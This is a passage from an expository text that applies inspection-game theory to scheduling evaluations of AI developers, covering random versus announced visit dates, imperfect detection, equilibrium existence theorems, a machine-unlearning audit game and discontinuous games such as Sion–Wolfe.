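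The evaluator doesn't draw these dates independently. It makes a single draw, and that number fixes every visit of the year. With two visits, the first falls between 1 January and 2 June and the second between 2 June and 14 October:

| Random number drawn | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 January | 22 June |
| 0.5 | 21 March | 25 August |
| 0.9 | 19 May | 6 October |

This prevents visits from bunching together, but a developer that knows the rule and notices the first visit can work out the exact date of the second.

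### Evaluations that miss lapses or raise false alarms

If a visit finds an existing lapse only with probability *d*, while the year-end evaluation still finds every lapse, the developer gains less by avoiding the visit. The evaluator then has to raise the density of visits to 1/(*d*(1 − *t*)) to keep the developer indifferent. As a result, the total probability reaches 1 earlier in the year, at 1 − *e*^(−*d*), and the average undetected time rises to *e*^(−*d*).

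With *d* = 0.5, the evaluator never visits after 24 May, and the lapse goes undetected for an average of 0.607 of a year. If the developer knew the date in advance, the evaluator's best choice would be the end of April, and the average would be 0.667 of a year. Randomising therefore reduces the undetected time by only 9%, compared with 26% when visits never miss a lapse.

Extra visits don't fully make up for visits that miss lapses. Two hidden visits that each miss half of all lapses allow an average of 0.434, worse than the 0.368 allowed by one visit that misses nothing. The 0.434 comes from a conjectured formula, for which Avenhaus and Krieger have strong evidence but no complete proof when there is more than one imperfect visit.

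False alarms can also harm the evaluator by revealing that the visit has happened. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002), the developer can't see the visit but does learn of any alarm. After a false alarm, it knows that the only visit before the end of the year is over, so its best response is to start its lapse at once. The harm is small if false alarms are rare. If one in ten visits to a complying developer raises a false alarm, and visits never miss a lapse, Rothenstein and Zamir's formula gives an average undetected time of 0.376, compared with 0.368 without false alarms. As false alarms become certain, so that the developer always learns of the visit, the average approaches 0.5.

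Rothenstein and Zamir count only the undetected time. In practice, a false alarm is also a nuisance to both sides, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Avenhaus and Krieger include this cost, a penalty for a detected lapse, and the option of complying all year. Their results are easiest to follow without errors. Measure the penalty by how long a lapse would have to go undetected for the developer's gain to cancel it out:

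- If this is less than 0.368 of a year, the developer lapses even against the best random schedule.
- If it is between 0.368 and 0.5, a random date can deter the developer but a known date can't.
- If it is more than 0.5, a known date in mid-year is enough.

For example, a penalty that cancels out five months' gain deters the developer only if the date is random. Secrecy makes this difference only for a fairly narrow range of penalties. An evaluator would probably find it hard to locate that range for an AI developer, because it would have to estimate what each month of a lapse is worth to the company.

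False alarms increase the penalty needed, but only slightly if they are rare and do the developer little harm. Suppose one visit in ten to a complying developer raises a false alarm, which harms the developer as much as a lapse lasting a fifth of a year would benefit it. The lower limit then rises from 0.368 to about 0.38.

### If the developer sees the visit

Diamond's results no longer hold if the developer notices the visit and can react to it, as it could with evaluators working in its offices.

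Avenhaus and Krieger solve this version too. The developer can start on 1 January or wait, and after each visit it can again start or wait. With *k* visits that each find an existing lapse with probability *d*, the value is

1/(1 + *kd*).

If visits never miss a lapse, this is 1/(*k* + 1), the same as for known, evenly spaced dates, so the evaluator loses nothing by publishing those dates. If visits sometimes miss lapses, the best dates are still evenly spaced, but all fall earlier in the year. Publishing also avoids the organisational trouble of surprise visits, which Avenhaus and Krieger say is substantial in nuclear safeguards.

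Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a report for the European Commission, suggest that an authority can use such results to work out the detection time from the number and quality of its inspections, or to set a target time and work out what inspections it needs. Suppose an evaluator wants to limit the average undetected time to 2.9 months. Three visible visits a year can't achieve this even if they detect every lapse, because they still allow three months. Four visits can, as long as each misses no more than 22% of existing lapses. With seven visits, each can miss up to 55%. An evaluator can therefore choose between a few thorough visits and many lighter ones, depending on how the cost divides between organising a visit and checking.

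More visits don't always produce compliance, because every visit to a complying developer risks another false alarm. In one of the monograph's examples, visits miss 80% of lapses, and 5% of visits to a complying developer raise a false alarm. The developer then prefers to lapse no matter how many visits there are.

According to Avenhaus and Krieger, an evaluator whose visits are visible can also pick a date at random, as long as the average date stays the same. This is true only because their model restricts the start of the developer's lapse to 1 January or right after a visit. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin to choose between 2 January and 30 December. The average date is in mid-year, but a developer that sees nobody on 2 January knows it is safe until 30 December. A developer free to start on 3 January would get almost the whole year whether or not the evaluator had come. A uniform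 draw over the whole year doesn't have this weakness and still holds the developer to 0.5.

The random timing that works best when visits are hidden does badly if the developer can see them. The average visit falls 0.368 of the way through the year, in mid-May, so a developer that waits for the evaluator to leave has an average of 0.632 of the year to itself. An evaluator that can't be sure of going unnoticed is safer visiting on a known date in mid-year, which limits the developer to half a year whether or not it sees the visit.

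## When an equilibrium is certain to exist

The schedules so far came from solving each game separately. If an evaluator changes the rules, for example by adding a second developer, it has to solve the new game from scratch, and that game may have no equilibrium. Several theorems give conditions on the players' choices and payoffs under which a game must have an equilibrium, and the evaluator can check these conditions before trying to solve the game.

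### Zero-sum games with finitely many dates

John von Neumann proved the first of these theorems in 1928, for two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. Let *g*(*i*, *j*) be the evaluator's payoff when it chooses date *i* and the developer chooses date *j*. With pure strategies, the highest payoff the evaluator can guarantee itself (the *max-min*) can be lower than the lowest payoff the developer can hold it to (the *min-max*). In the spring-or-autumn game, the max-min was −1 and the min-max was +1.

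According to Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, von Neumann brought in mixed strategies to close this gap. He had each player choose probabilities and then draw a numbered slip from an urn. If the evaluator picks date *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the developer picks date *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, the evaluator's average payoff is

*h*(*p*, *q*) = the sum of *g*(*i*, *j*) × *p*ᵢ × *q*ⱼ over all pairs of dates.

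Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that

max over *p* of min over *q* of *h*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *h*(*p*, *q*).

Every finite zero-sum game therefore has a value, and each player has a mixed strategy that secures it.

The theorem applies to any finite number of strategies, however large. An evaluator spreading four visits over 52 weeks, for example, has 270,725 sets of dates to choose from. The theorem also applies to games with many moves, such as Dresher's, because von Neumann counted a complete plan for the whole game as one strategy.

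Critics have called his solution too defensive, since it gives a player only the best result it can secure in the worst case. That is less of a drawback if the opponent wants the opposite of what the player wants, but many games between evaluators and developers aren't zero-sum.

### Nash's theorem for all finite games

John Nash proved that a game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies if it has finitely many players and each has finitely many pure strategies. The payoffs can be any numbers, so the game need not be zero-sum. For example, the theorem would cover one evaluator that divides its visits among five developers, even if an accident at one developer harmed all six players.

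The proof in Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, takes less than a page. It is easiest to follow with the game from earlier in which the evaluator decides whether to evaluate and the developer decides whether to lapse. With perfect evaluations, the developer's best responses were as follows:

| How often the evaluator evaluates | How often the developer should lapse |
|---|---|
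| Less than 20% of periods | Always |
| Exactly 20% of periods | Any frequency from 0% to 100% |
| More than 20% of periods | Never |

The evaluator's best responses have the same form. The evaluator should never evaluate if the developer lapses in less than 10% of periods, and always evaluate if it lapses in more than 10%. At exactly 10%, every frequency of evaluation is equally good.

Nash's argument has three steps.

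1. **The best responses form a convex set.** A set is convex if it contains everything that lies between any two of its members. If two strategies are both best responses, a lottery between them pays the average of two equal amounts, so it is a best response too.
2. **The best responses change without sudden gaps.** If the evaluator's frequency rises towards 20% through 19%, 19.9% and so on, the developer should always lapse. At 20% itself, always lapsing must then still be among the best responses, because average payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities. Mathematicians call this property a *closed graph*.
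3. **Some combination of strategies is a best response to itself.** This follows from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded and convex set a non-empty convex part of that same set, and the rule has a closed graph. Then at least one point belongs to the part assigned to it. Such a point is called a *fixed point*. In Nash's proof, each point is a combination of strategies, one for each player, and the rule assigns to it all the combinations of best responses. A fixed point is therefore an equilibrium.

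Mixing matters because it provides the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires. Suppose the evaluator starts from some frequency, the developer responds to it, and the evaluator responds to that. If the evaluator starts below 20%, the developer always lapses, so the evaluator responds by evaluating in every period. If it starts above 20%, the developer complies, so the evaluator responds by never evaluating. The response drops from 100% to 0% as the starting frequency passes 20%. It can equal the starting frequency only at exactly 20%, where the developer may mix in any proportion, and it could not do so even there if the players were limited to pure strategies.

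According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann's 1928 proof contains a chain of responses much like this one, but he didn't describe it in terms of fixed points. He made that connection in a 1937 paper on economic growth.

### Any moment of the year

If the evaluator can come at any moment, it has infinitely many pure strategies and Nash's theorem no longer applies. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extends the result to such games. It proves that a game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's set of pure strategies is compact and each player's payoff is continuous. The proof also assumes a technical condition that any ordinary range of dates meets.

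A range of dates is compact if it has a beginning and an end and includes both. A year that runs from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both end points, but not if it leaves out the final moment, because the evaluator could then choose later and later dates that approach one it may not choose. A calendar that runs forever isn't compact either. More generally, every infinite sequence of choices from a compact set has a subsequence that converges to a choice in the set.

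A payoff is continuous if a small enough shift in any player's choice changes it by as little as one likes. Diamond's game does not meet this condition, but it has an equilibrium anyway.

A small change to Diamond's rules would make his payoffs continuous. Suppose a lapse leaves traces that build up, so that a visit's chance of detecting it rises steadily from zero at the start to certainty after seven days. If the developer starts on 1 April and the evaluator arrives at the same moment, the visit misses the lapse, which then runs for about 274 days until the year-end evaluation. A visit one day later has a one-in-seven chance of detecting the lapse, which lowers the average undetected time to about 235 days. Moving either date by an hour never changes this average by more than about 52 hours, so Glicksberg's theorem applies.

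One way to see why the theorem is true is to approximate the year by finer and finer grids of dates:

1. Let both players choose only from dates one hour apart. This game is finite, so it has an equilibrium.
2. Now let one player choose any moment. Every moment is within half an hour of a grid date, so the player can gain at most about 26 hours of undetected time by leaving the grid. With dates one minute apart, it can gain at most about 26 minutes.
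3. Repeat this with ever finer grids, which gives an endless list of pairs of lotteries. Lotteries over a compact set of dates form a compact set themselves, so some sub-list of these pairs closes in on a limiting pair.
4. The average payoffs close in on those of the limiting pair as well, and the possible gain from changing strategy shrinks to zero. The limiting pair is therefore an equilibrium.

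The second and fourth steps need continuity, which is why Krieger needed a separate proof for Diamond's game. The third step needs compactness, since otherwise the lotteries could approach a date that isn't available to choose.

Glicksberg's own proof also used approximation, but he approximated the lotteries instead of the dates. He picked finitely many lotteries such that every other lottery was close to one of them, applied Kakutani's theorem to their mixtures, and then made the definition of "close" ever stricter.

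Continuity also helps an evaluator that must estimate the developer's payoffs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 1*, from a graduate course at MIT, shows that equilibria don't disappear in the limit if strategy sets are compact and payoffs change continuously. So if the calculated equilibria converge as the estimates approach the true payoffs, they converge to an equilibrium of the true game. However, the true game may also have equilibria that aren't close to any equilibrium of the estimated games.

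### When nobody needs to randomise

Some games have an equilibrium in pure strategies, so an evaluator could play them without a lottery. Wolitzky gives a standard set of conditions that guarantee such an equilibrium, which he credits to Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Glicksberg. Each player's set of pure strategies must be non-empty, compact and convex, and each player's payoff must be continuous and *quasi-concave* in its own choice. Quasi-concave means that, for any target payoff and any fixed choices by the others, the player's choices that give at least the target form a convex set. If the choice is a single number, the payoff can't fall and then rise again as that number increases.

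Nash's theorem is a special case because, if each lottery counts as a single choice, a player's average payoff is linear in its own probabilities, and any linear function is quasi-concave. The minimax theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928 already covered more than his games required, since it applied to any continuous payoff that is quasi-concave in one player's choice and quasi-convex in the other's.

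Choices of dates usually fail the condition. If the developer in Diamond's game knows that the visit will be mid-year, it does equally well by starting on 1 January or at the time of the visit, but starting in late May gets it only about five weeks. The payoff has two peaks, and a date between two good dates may be a bad one. The payoff from choosing *how much* to do is more likely to have a single peak, because more effort often helps up to some point, after which its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

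### How much to delete and how much to test

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of this kind between an AI company and an auditor. People ask the company to delete their personal data, but deleting the data does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. *Machine unlearning* methods adjust the model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. Thorough unlearning tends to make the model worse, so the company has a reason to do less than it should.

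The company chooses a number *ε*. Zero means complete removal, a larger number means less thorough removal, and infinity means ignoring the requests. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, *m*, at a cost of *c* each. Neither sees the other's choice. The probability that at least one test finds remaining influence is

1 − *e*^(−*mε*).

The company's loss in model quality is *A*/*ε*, where *A* depends on the model and grows with the square of the share of data to be deleted. If the auditor catches it, the company pays a fine *F* and must redo the unlearning at a set level *ε*₀, so its payoff is −*A*/*ε*₀ − *F* instead of −*A*/*ε*. The auditor counts the fine as income and also cares about thorough deletion. But the company can't see *m*, so the auditor can't influence *ε* through *m* and maximises its expected income from fines minus the cost of testing.

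The theorems above don't apply to this game as it stands. The auditor's range has no upper end, so it isn't compact. The company's range includes infinity, but the company's payoff falls without limit as *ε* approaches zero.

One remedy is to cut off the parts of each range that no player would use. The auditor's best response is

*m* = ln(*Fε*/*c*)/*ε* if *ε* is above *c*/*F*, and no tests otherwise.

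The auditor's best number of tests, *m*, is never more than *F*/(2.718*c*), or about 7.4 if the fine is 20 and a test costs 1. Against so few tests, the company has no reason to choose an *ε* below a certain positive level. It also has no reason to choose an extremely high *ε*, because the auditor would still run enough tests to make a lower one better. The ranges of *ε* and *m* can therefore be limited to compact ones without removing any choice that matters. The company's payoff has a single peak in *ε* and the auditor's has a single peak in *m*, so the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

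Lin and colleagues took a different route, which also shows that there is only one equilibrium. They worked out both best responses and combined them into one equation with one unknown. The auditor's best response requires

*mε* = ln(*Fε*/*c*),

and the company's requires

*mε* = *A* / ((*F* + *A*/*ε*₀)*ε* − *A*).

The right-hand side of the first equation rises with *ε* and that of the second falls, so they can be equal at only one value of *ε*. That value exists because the first starts below the second and ends above it. No formula gives it directly, but a computer can find it easily. The table uses a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test, and Lin and colleagues' values for the model and for *ε*₀ (0.1).

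| Share of data to delete | *ε* | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

(An auditor can run 7.4 tests on average by sometimes running seven and sometimes eight.)

Between 5% and 25%, the auditor runs slightly fewer tests even though the company deletes less thoroughly, because careless deletion is easier to detect and each test is more effective. Lin and colleagues point out that this fits China's decision to require less frequent audits of how companies handle personal information, but that decision could have many other causes. They set the value for the model using a small digit-recognition program with 7,850 parameters, so the figures are not estimates for a frontier model.

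The first row also shows a weakness in the model. With 2% of the data to delete, the company deletes more thoroughly than the 0.1 standard it would have to meet after being caught, yet it still pays the fine 40% of the time because the formula treats any remaining influence as a violation. A regulator would probably want to fine only companies that missed the standard, but the company's payoff would then jump at 0.1 and the proof would no longer work.

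### Finding an equilibrium and getting there

Most games have no such proof of uniqueness, and players can't work out which equilibrium to expect just from knowing that one exists. Suppose two evaluators each choose one of two developers to visit, and each gets 1 if they choose different developers and 0 if they choose the same one. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, one for each way of splitting the developers between the evaluators. In a third equilibrium, each evaluator tosses a coin to decide, and half the time they choose the same developer. If each evaluator plays its part in a different pure equilibrium, they always choose the same developer.

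In zero-sum games, multiple equilibria are harmless. Nash noted in 1950 that they all give the players the same average payoffs. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he added that any good strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any good strategy for the other. An evaluator in such a game can therefore pick any of its best lotteries without worrying about which equilibrium the developer has in mind.

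The existence proofs also don't help much in calculating an equilibrium, because Kakutani's theorem proves that a fixed point exists without locating it. Tanaka, in *Proof of Constructive Version of the Fan-Glicksberg Fixed Point Theorem*, notes that nobody can prove this theorem, or Glicksberg's extension of it, by a method that constructs the point. Constructive methods do exist for *approximate* equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. An approximate equilibrium is probably good enough for an evaluator, whose payoff estimates will be rough anyway.

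Finite zero-sum games are easier to solve because their best strategies solve a system of linear inequalities, which standard software can handle. For other games, the work can grow quickly. After solving a simplified version of three-person poker, Nash thought that much more complex games might require approximate methods.

Players may not play an equilibrium even when it is unique and easy to calculate. Wolitzky observes that if people play a game repeatedly and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, but it is harder to tell whether it will settle at all.

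If the two sides take turns responding to each other's last choice, whether they approach an equilibrium depends on the game. In the unlearning game with 5% of the data to delete, if the auditor starts with one test, the company chooses an *ε* of 0.31. The auditor responds with 5.9 tests, the company lowers *ε* to 0.15, and the auditor moves to 7.3 tests, very close to the equilibrium. In the game of evaluating or not, the two sides repeat the same cycle of choices forever.

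Real players would also struggle to follow such steps, because an auditor can't observe *ε* and a developer may not know how thoroughly the auditor tested. This matters less to the evaluator in a zero-sum game, where its best lottery secures the game's value whatever the developer does.

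## When payoffs jump: games without an equilibrium, and how existence is restored

Glicksberg's theorem doesn't cover the most natural timing games, because a visit just before a lapse and a visit just after it have very different results. Diamond's game has an equilibrium despite its jump, but some other games with jumps have none, so an evaluator in one of them has no best schedule to calculate.

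In Diamond's game, an evaluator that knows when the lapse starts has no best response, because there is no first moment after the start. Changing the rule for ties, so that a visit also catches a lapse that starts at that very moment, only moves the problem to the developer. Suppose the developer knows that the evaluator will come at midnight, as 1 April begins. It gains nothing by starting at midnight and 274 days by starting a day later. It gains more by starting an hour after midnight, and more still by starting a minute after. Its best choice would be the first moment after midnight, which doesn't exist either.

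Randomising removes the problem in Diamond's game because the two dates almost never coincide when the evaluator draws from a continuous distribution. Diamond's solution is an equilibrium under either rule for ties, and the average undetected time is the same.

### A lapse whose traces last half a year

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game that has no equilibrium even when the players can randomise. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) describes it as a contest between two armies over two battlefields, one of which already holds some of the second army's troops. The same game can also model evaluations.

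The developer lapses briefly at some moment *x* of the year, and the traces last exactly half a year. The evaluator makes a single visit at *y*, and there is no year-end evaluation. Neither knows the other's date. The developer's payoff is

- −1 if *x* < *y* < *x* + 1/2, because the visit finds the traces
- 0 if *y* = *x* or *y* = *x* + 1/2
- +1 otherwise, because the visit comes too early or too late.

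The game is zero-sum. A payoff of 0 is a draw, which counts as a 50% chance that the visit finds the lapse, so an average payoff of *w* means that the evaluator finds the lapse with probability (1 − *w*)/2.

In *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) find that the highest average payoff the developer can guarantee itself is 1/3, while the lowest the evaluator can hold it to is 3/7. Equivalently, the evaluator can guarantee at least a 2/7 chance (28.6%) of finding the lapse, and the developer can keep that chance to at most 1/3 (33.3%). These guarantees don't meet, so the game has no value. It also has no equilibrium, because in an equilibrium of a zero-sum game both guarantees would equal the equilibrium payoff.

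The evaluator gets its 2/7 by visiting at the end of March with probability 1/7, at mid-year with probability 2/7 and at the last moment of the year with probability 4/7.

| When the developer lapses | Chance that the visit finds it |
|---|---|
| 1 January | 2/7 |
| Between 1 January and the end of March | 3/7 |
| End of March | 5/14 |
| Between the end of March and mid-year | 2/7 |
| Mid-year | 3/7 |
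| Between mid-year and the last moment | 4/7 |
| Last moment of the year | 2/7 |

The developer gets its guarantee by lapsing on 1 January, at mid-year or at the last moment, each with probability 1/3. An evaluator who visits on 1 January then finds the lapse with probability 1/6, and one who visits at any other moment finds it with probability 1/3.

It takes a little more work to see why neither side can do better. Suppose the evaluator knows the developer's lottery, in which the lapse comes before mid-year with probability *a*. A visit just before mid-year, late enough to follow nearly all of those lapses, finds the lapse with a probability of almost *a*. A visit at the last moment finds it with a probability of at least (1 − *a*)/2. If the evaluator chooses the first option a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time, it finds the lapse with a probability of at least almost

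*a*/3 + (2/3) × (1 − *a*)/2 = 1/3,

whatever *a* is. So no lottery lets the developer guarantee a lower figure.

Now suppose the developer knows the evaluator's lottery. Let *a* be the probability of a visit before mid-year, *c* that of a visit at the last moment, and *r* that of a visit in between, mid-year included. A lapse at the last moment has a chance of *c*/2 of being found. For a lapse on 1 January the chance is at most *a* + *r*/2. For a lapse just before mid-year, late enough to follow nearly all the early visits, it is close to *r*. A developer that mixes these three in the proportions 4:2:1 faces a chance of at most about

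(4/7)(*c*/2) + (2/7)(*a* + *r*/2) + (1/7)*r* = (2/7)(*a* + *r* + *c*) = 2/7.

Each argument depends on one player getting closer to mid-year than the other without reaching it. If both dates fall before mid-year, the later one wins. A player who knows the other's lottery can always find a date late enough, but if neither knows the other's, they can't both come later. Aspect and Ewerhart explain the gap the same way.

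The end of the year also matters a lot. A developer that lapses at the last moment gets at least a draw because the game ends before the evaluator can check again, whereas a real evaluator could come back in January.

### What a calendar does to the game

With a finite calendar there is always a next date, so best responses exist and von Neumann's theorem guarantees a value. The Sion–Wolfe game is a limiting case of such finite games, yet it has no solution. Krieger remarked that such a case would be surprising.

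Aspect and Ewerhart divided the year into equal steps and solved the resulting games. If the number of steps is even, the evaluator finds the lapse 30% of the time. If it is odd, no date lies exactly half a year after another, so the modeller has to decide how to treat visits slightly less or slightly more than half a year after the lapse. The table uses 13 four-week periods, so half a year is six and a half periods.

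| Rule for the traces | Developer's average payoff | Chance that the visit finds the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| A visit after 6 periods finds them, one after 7 doesn't | 3/7 | 28.6% |
| Both visits are draws | 2/5 | 30% |
| Traces last 7 periods, with a draw at exactly 7 | 1/3 | 33.3% |
| Traces last 6 periods, with a draw at exactly 6 | 1/2 | 25% |

These figures don't converge as the calendar gets finer. If both sides choose among midnights and the traces last exactly half the year, the evaluator finds the lapse 28.6% of the time in an ordinary year and 30% in a leap year. The last row lies outside the range between the two guarantees, so the finite games don't even bound what either side can guarantee when it may choose any moment.

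The best lotteries don't converge to an equilibrium either. With monthly dates, the developer should lapse on 1 January or 1 June, with probability 1/5 each, and otherwise at the end of the year. The evaluator should visit on 1 June or 1 July, with probability 1/5 each, and otherwise at the end of the year. As the calendar gets finer, the June date moves towards mid-year and merges with it in the limit. A lapse on 1 January then gives an average payoff of 3/5 against the evaluator's limiting lottery, while a visit at the last moment holds the average to 1/5 against the developer's, so each side would want to change its strategy.

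The game's lack of a value depends on the traces lasting exactly half a year. If they last seven months, the game has a value even when both sides can choose any moment, and the evaluator finds the lapse a third of the time. If they last five months, the game also has a value, but the evaluator finds the lapse only a quarter of the time. No real log disappears after exactly half a year, so an evaluator is unlikely to face this exact game. But small differences in how long the traces last may well matter, since the evaluator's chance of finding the lapse falls from a third to a quarter as their life drops from slightly above half a year to slightly below.

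### Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions

In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published conditions that guarantee a mixed-strategy equilibrium in a game whose payoffs jump. They had price competition in mind, where a firm that charges slightly less than its rival takes the whole market. In *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms* (1986), Maskin used a special case in which payoffs jump only where the two players' choices are equal, which is also where they jump in Diamond's game.

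Each player chooses from a compact range, and payoffs are bounded. Three further conditions apply when each choice is a single date:

- **Where the jumps are.** For any date one player picks, the other player has only a few dates at which payoffs jump. All the jumps lie along a finite number of lines, such as *y* = *x*.
- **The total.** The sum of the players' payoffs is *upper semicontinuous*, which means that the total at a jump is at least as high as any total it approaches nearby. One player's sudden loss then has to be matched by the other's gain. Zero-sum games always pass.
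- **Leaving a date.** Each player can move away from any date without a sudden loss. It may toss a coin, biased if necessary, between moving slightly earlier and slightly later. The same coin has to work against every date the opponent might choose. Dasgupta and Maskin call this *weak lower semicontinuity*.

Their proof follows the equilibria of finer and finer calendars to a limit. According to Khan and colleagues, the conditions ensure that the equilibrium payoffs carry over to the limit and that no change of strategy suddenly becomes more profitable there. Both properties fail in the Sion–Wolfe game, and checking the third condition shows where.

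Before the end of the year, a developer in Diamond's game can always start its lapse slightly later. A visit at the original moment still misses the lapse, and the developer loses only the short delay. At the end of the year it can't move later, but a lapse that starts then gains it nothing. The evaluator can also move its visit slightly later without a sudden loss, or slightly earlier at the end of the year. Diamond's game therefore meets all three conditions, so an evaluator could have known that an equilibrium existed before anyone calculated it.

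The Sion–Wolfe game also satisfies the condition in the middle of the year. For example, a lapse on 1 April draws against a visit at the same moment and against a visit exactly half a year later. If the developer moves the lapse slightly later, it beats the earlier visit but loses to the later one, because the traces of the lapse now last until that visit. If it moves the lapse slightly earlier, the results are reversed. If it chooses between the two moves by tossing a fair coin, its average payoff is 0 against either visit, the same as for the draw.

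At the ends of the year, a player can move in only one direction:

| Date | Opponent's date that causes the trouble | What happens when the player moves slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lapses on 1 January | Visit at mid-year | It can only move later, and the draw becomes a loss |
| Developer lapses at the last moment | Visit at the last moment | It can only move earlier, and the draw becomes a loss |
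| Evaluator visits at the last moment | Lapse at the last moment | It can only move earlier, and the draw becomes a loss |

The game fails the third condition only at these three dates. An evaluator designing its own timing game should therefore check the first and last possible dates with particular care. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a game that fails them may still have an equilibrium.

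### Reny's better-reply security

Later work replaced these conditions with one that isn't stated in terms of lines or calendars. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) surveys the results, many of which go back to Reny's 1999 paper. A player can *secure* a payoff against an opponent's strategy if it has a strategy that still yields at least that payoff when the opponent changes its strategy slightly.

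A game is *better-reply secure* if, whenever payoffs approach a limit as the players' strategies approach a pair that isn't an equilibrium, at least one player can secure strictly more than its own payoff in that limit. A game with compact strategy sets and bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if it is better-reply secure when the players' strategies are lotteries.

The proofs in this literature work by contradiction. If a game has no equilibrium, then at every pair of strategies some player has a strictly better reply. Because these better replies are secure, they can be combined into a rule to which a fixed-point theorem applies. At the fixed point, a player's strategy would have to be a better reply than itself, which is impossible.

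Two simpler properties together imply better-reply security. A game is *payoff secure* if, at every pair of strategies, each player can secure almost the payoff it gets there. It is *reciprocally upper semicontinuous* if, whenever one player's payoff jumps down, another's jumps up. This second property is weaker than Dasgupta and Maskin's condition on the total payoff, because the gain needn't be as large as the loss.

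Diamond's game has both properties. A player can move its whole lottery slightly later to avoid dates where the opponent has concentrated probability. A small shift by the opponent then makes little difference.

*On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) finds that the Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure as long as both players choose single dates. For example, if the evaluator is certain to visit around mid-year, the developer can lapse at the end of the year and escape even if the visit moves a little. But the game isn't payoff secure when the players use lotteries. Suppose the evaluator visits at mid-year with probability 1/3 and at the last moment with probability 2/3, and the developer lapses on 1 January. The evaluator finds the lapse only if it visits at mid-year and wins the coin toss, which happens one time in six. If it moves the mid-year visit a minute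 earlier, it finds the lapse one time in three. No lottery protects the developer from such small shifts, because the evaluator can move its mid-year visit slightly earlier and still arrive after nearly all the dates the developer uses before mid-year.

Checking the payoffs for pairs of dates is therefore not enough. In *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe’s Game*, Boudreau and Schwartz (2019) restore equilibrium with a slight change to the game. They attribute the original game's lack of an equilibrium to "hiding spots", where payoff security fails, and find the same problem in several other games.

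The condition on jumps matters more when a game is not zero-sum. Suppose an undetected lapse leads to an accident that is worse for the developer than getting caught. If a visit at the moment the lapse starts misses it, but a visit a minute later would catch it, both players' payoffs drop when the two times coincide. The game is then no longer reciprocally upper semicontinuous. Counting a simultaneous visit as a catch removes the problem.

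### Letting the rule for ties adjust

Dasgupta, Maskin and Reny take the payoffs as given and look for conditions on them that guarantee an equilibrium. Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, instead let the payoffs vary at the jumps, which they argue are often arbitrary there. For example, a model of two shops may assume that customers split equally when both are equally attractive, although nothing about the shops requires that. Simon and Zame therefore determine the rule for ties as part of the solution.

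At a jump, the rule may assign any payoffs that are limits of the payoffs from nearby choices, or an average of such limits. Simon and Zame proved that if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs bounded, then under at least one such rule the players have lotteries that are best responses to each other. Their theorem does not restrict where the jumps occur or in which direction they go.

Simple tie-breaking rules can give the Sion–Wolfe game an equilibrium. One such rule is that the evaluator wins every tie, so it finds the lapse even if it visits at the exact moment of the lapse or exactly half a year later. The evaluator can then visit at mid-year or at the last moment of the year with equal probability. The mid-year visit finds every lapse from the first half of the year and the other finds every lapse from the second half, so the evaluator finds the lapse at least 50% of the time.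 The developer can hold it to 50% by lapsing on 1 January or at the last moment of the year with equal probability, so the game has a value of 50% and these strategies form an equilibrium.

The game also has a value if the developer wins every tie, but the developer then lapses at the last moment, and the evaluator's chance of detecting the lapse is zero.

Both rules change the outcome only when two dates coincide or are exactly half a year apart. Yet one gives the evaluator a 50% chance and the other gives it none, because both players' best dates are those where ties occur. The same changes do not affect the value of Diamond's game.

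Khan and colleagues object that a new rule for ties makes a new game, whose solution may not apply to the old one. In an auction, for example, bidders read the rule for equal bids along with the other rules, although for a large class of auctions the choice of that rule does not matter. They also give an example in which the method leads to a bad strategy. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. The second receives the number it chose, except that it receives 2 if it chooses 0, so it should always choose 0. The first also receives its own number, except that it receives 2 if both choose 0. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and receive 2. If the payoffs at 0 may be adjusted to match those nearby, both players choose 1 and receive 1.

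The objection is strong where outsiders have fixed the rule. An evaluator and a developer can write their own, however. They could agree that an evaluator arriving on a given day may examine everything that happened on that day, and that the developer must keep its logs for a few days longer than the period under review. Such terms would settle the ties in the evaluator's favour at little expense. (A different kind of tie, where the developer is indifferent between complying and lapsing, becomes important when the evaluator announces its odds in advance.)

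### When almost the best is good enough

The developer that wanted the first moment after midnight has no best response, but if it starts within a minute, it loses at most a minute. In an approximate equilibrium, a player may still be able to gain by changing strategy, but by no more than a small amount *ε*.

Some games have no exact equilibrium but have an approximate one for every *ε* above zero. Khan and colleagues describe two shops on a one-kilometre street. The first is licensed to open only in the first 800 metres, and the second only in the last 200. Customers are spread evenly and go to the nearer shop, so both shops want to be as close as possible to the 800-metre mark. If the second shop stands on the mark and the first a step before it, the first gets almost 80% of the customers. If the first moves onto the mark too, it gets only half. No exact equilibrium exists because the first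 shop can always gain a little by moving closer to the mark without reaching it. But if it stands close enough, the most it could still gain is less than *ε*.

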